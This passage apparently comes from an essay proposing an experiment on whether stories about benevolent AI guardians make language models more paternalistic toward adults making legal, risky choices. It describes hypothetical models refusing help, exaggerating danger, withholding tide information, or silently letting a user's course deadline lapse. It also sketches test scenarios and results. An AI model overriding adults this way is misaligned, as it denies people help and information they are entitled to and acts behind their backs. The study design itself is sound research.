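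Each model would answer 400 requests from adults who want to do something legal that mainly endangers themselves. For example, a seventy-year-old woman might ask for help planning to sail alone from Scotland to Norway. A respectful assistant would point out that she hasn't mentioned a radio, then help with the route. An overprotective one might refuse, exaggerate the danger or leave out information about the tides. Some of the requests could come from *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), which already uses ones that set wellbeing against autonomy.

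What models say may differ from what they do, so a second test would have them act. A model might manage a man's calendar and bank account, and have the chance to let the deadline for his motorcycle course pass without telling him. The researchers would also need cases where the model should step in, such as when a ten-year-old wants to sail alone, because otherwise a model that did whatever anyone asked would get a perfect score.

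Suppose models given no stories about AI override 10 per cent of the adults' choices, and models given stories about successful guardians override 16 per cent. With 400 requests, the difference would probably not be due to chance, provided the repeated runs agreed. If the second group did no worse on the existing tests for deception and power-seeking, those tests would have failed to detect the change.

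The third set of stories would show whether a warning works on a model as it does on a human reader. The model might learn that taking over people's lives is wrong, or only that kind machines do this. If the model became more controlling, developers would have a reason to leave "With Folded Hands" out of their training text, or to add an explanation of what the humanoids should have done when Aurora wanted to keep her needles.
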